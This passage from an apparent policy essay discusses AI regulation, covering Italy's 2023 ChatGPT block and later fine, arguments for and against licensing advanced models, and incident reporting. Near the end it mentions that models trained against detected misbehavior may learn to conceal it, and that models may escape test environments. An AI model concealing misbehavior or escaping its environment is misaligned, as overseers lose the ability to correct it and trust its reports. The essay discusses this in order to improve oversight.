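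However, most of the changes were easy, since OpenAI could write notices and add forms in days. The Garante had also wanted people to be able to correct false statements that ChatGPT made about them. OpenAI said this wasn't technically possible at the time and offered to delete the information instead. Children could lie when asked to confirm their age, and the Garante later had to ask for a proper age check. As with Tesla's advertising, a clear demand and a deadline that was costly to miss got a quick response where the remedy was simple.

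The block also hurt users. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) studied programmers who shared their work on the website GitHub. They found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. People in Italy also made more use of tools for getting around such blocks, whereas robotaxi passengers have no similar way around a suspension.

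The Garante did not fine OpenAI until December 2024, almost 21 months after the block. The €15 million fine was for OpenAI's earlier handling of personal data, its failure to report the data breach to the authority and its lack of age checks. The Garante also ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times what the company had earned in Italy during the period in question. The company appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

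The fine could hardly have caused the changes of April 2023, although the prospect of one may have encouraged them. The fine might still have influenced other developers, as fining one paper mill influenced other mills nearby, but the court's decision will have weakened that effect. One case isn't enough to conclude that blocks generally work better than fines. The Garante used the block first, when OpenAI had the most to fix and had just started to attract worldwide attention. With a new product and 26 other EU countries watching, OpenAI had good reason to settle quickly.

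### Should advanced models need a license?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he would create an agency to license the most capable AI systems and revoke the licenses of developers that broke safety standards. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system that September, but Congress has not adopted one.

Supporters of licensing can point out that fines deter less when a catastrophe would cost more than the developer owns. Losing a license would also cost a large developer far more than the state fines do. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, suspending its whole business would cost $185 million in revenue each day. A 1-in-185 chance of a one-day suspension would therefore cost it $1 million on average, as much as California's maximum fine.

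Reed and colleagues also argue that reviewing a company's conduct after the fact becomes an ineffective way to manage risk when AI agents make and carry out decisions by themselves, because the agents may do things nobody foresaw. They want regulators to become more active, which doesn't necessarily mean licensing. A regulator that waits for complaints may be too late, particularly with an open-weight model that nobody can recall.

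The best objection to requiring a permit is that nobody knows what the test should be. Reed and colleagues note that regulators tend to require testing and certification for systems such as self-driving cars, where the rules can be specific to one activity. A car has to drive safely and obey traffic laws, but a general-purpose model may advise patients, write software and manage someone's investments, often after another company has adapted it. It could pass every test its regulator thought of and then fail in a use nobody had considered.

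This objection is weaker if the license covers only a few extreme dangers. A regulator can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons or break into computers without knowing how it performs as an investment adviser. Developers already run such tests. The regulator would still have to decide what result is good enough, and it would need staff who understood the tests as well as the developers do.

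Licensing could also protect companies that are already large, which is why Altman's support made some people suspicious. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argued that licensing would concentrate the industry further and that governments couldn't enforce it as training models became cheaper. A revenue threshold like the states' $500 million would exempt small companies, but a small company could then release a dangerous model without a license. A threshold based on computing power would miss capable models that needed less of it.

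Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just outside it. Yew and colleagues describe how Chrysler designed a car in 2001 so that American emissions rules would treat it as a light truck. They expect similar tactics from AI companies, such as having a person approve an AI system's decisions so that it no longer seems autonomous, even if that person rarely disagrees with it. Companies could avoid duties to publish and report in the same way, so the objection isn't specific to licensing, but they have more reason to avoid needing a license.

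Requiring approval for each new version would also delay repairs. The regulator could exempt urgent safety updates, but it would then have to trust the developer's description of an update, and Volkswagen described new cheating software as an improvement. Foreign developers might not apply for a license at all. Blocking their websites would stop some users but do little about copies of open-weight models.

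Suspending a widely used model would also hurt many people who had nothing to do with the fault, since hospitals, schools and businesses may have built their work around it. As with robotaxis, narrower restrictions would be a more believable threat. The regulator could require the developer to turn off one feature, such as the model's ability to run programs on other computers, or limit it to customers whose identity the developer has checked. It could do this under a license or a power like the Commission's.

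Italy's experience weakens the case for a general licensing system, because a regulator can stop a hosted chatbot after release, but not the case for requiring approval before a company publishes the weights of a model that could help someone kill many people. Dangerous tests are harder to classify. The government could require permission for them, or let companies run them under published rules and give an inspector the power to stop them. Either approach would have offered more protection in July 2026 than a license to sell the finished product.

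### Reporting the repair

Under either penalties or surveillance, a government has to find out whether a repair worked. Hochberg argues that training a model against misbehavior its developer has detected may teach the model to conceal that behavior rather than stop it. Since developers hold the evidence, he proposes that they report to an independent body on incidents, the repairs they made and independent checks of the results.

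The American laws require much less. An incident report has to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description, and the states' forms also include a question about whether the incident involved the developer's own use of the model. The developer doesn't have to say what it changed afterward. Europe's requirement to report possible corrective measures is closer to Hochberg's proposal, but listing measures doesn't test whether they worked. New York could probably go further without a new law, because its AI office may require information about what happened after a critical incident.

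The independent body would need to check the repair with tests the developer had not used to make it, just as California's DMV would need to test Waymo's cars on closures the cars had not encountered. The body could keep some of its tests secret. It would also need access to the repaired model and to records from before and after the change, and the developer would have to face a serious penalty for withholding either.

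Hochberg's proposal would be most useful if it covered more than the incidents the states now count. The body would see very few repairs if it heard only about deaths, injuries and billion-dollar losses. If it also heard about escapes from test environments, it could compare the repairs that different developers had tried and warn other developers when a repair failed. Developers might resist sharing this information with competitors, but the body could publish the type of fault and the result of the check without naming the company or revealing its code.
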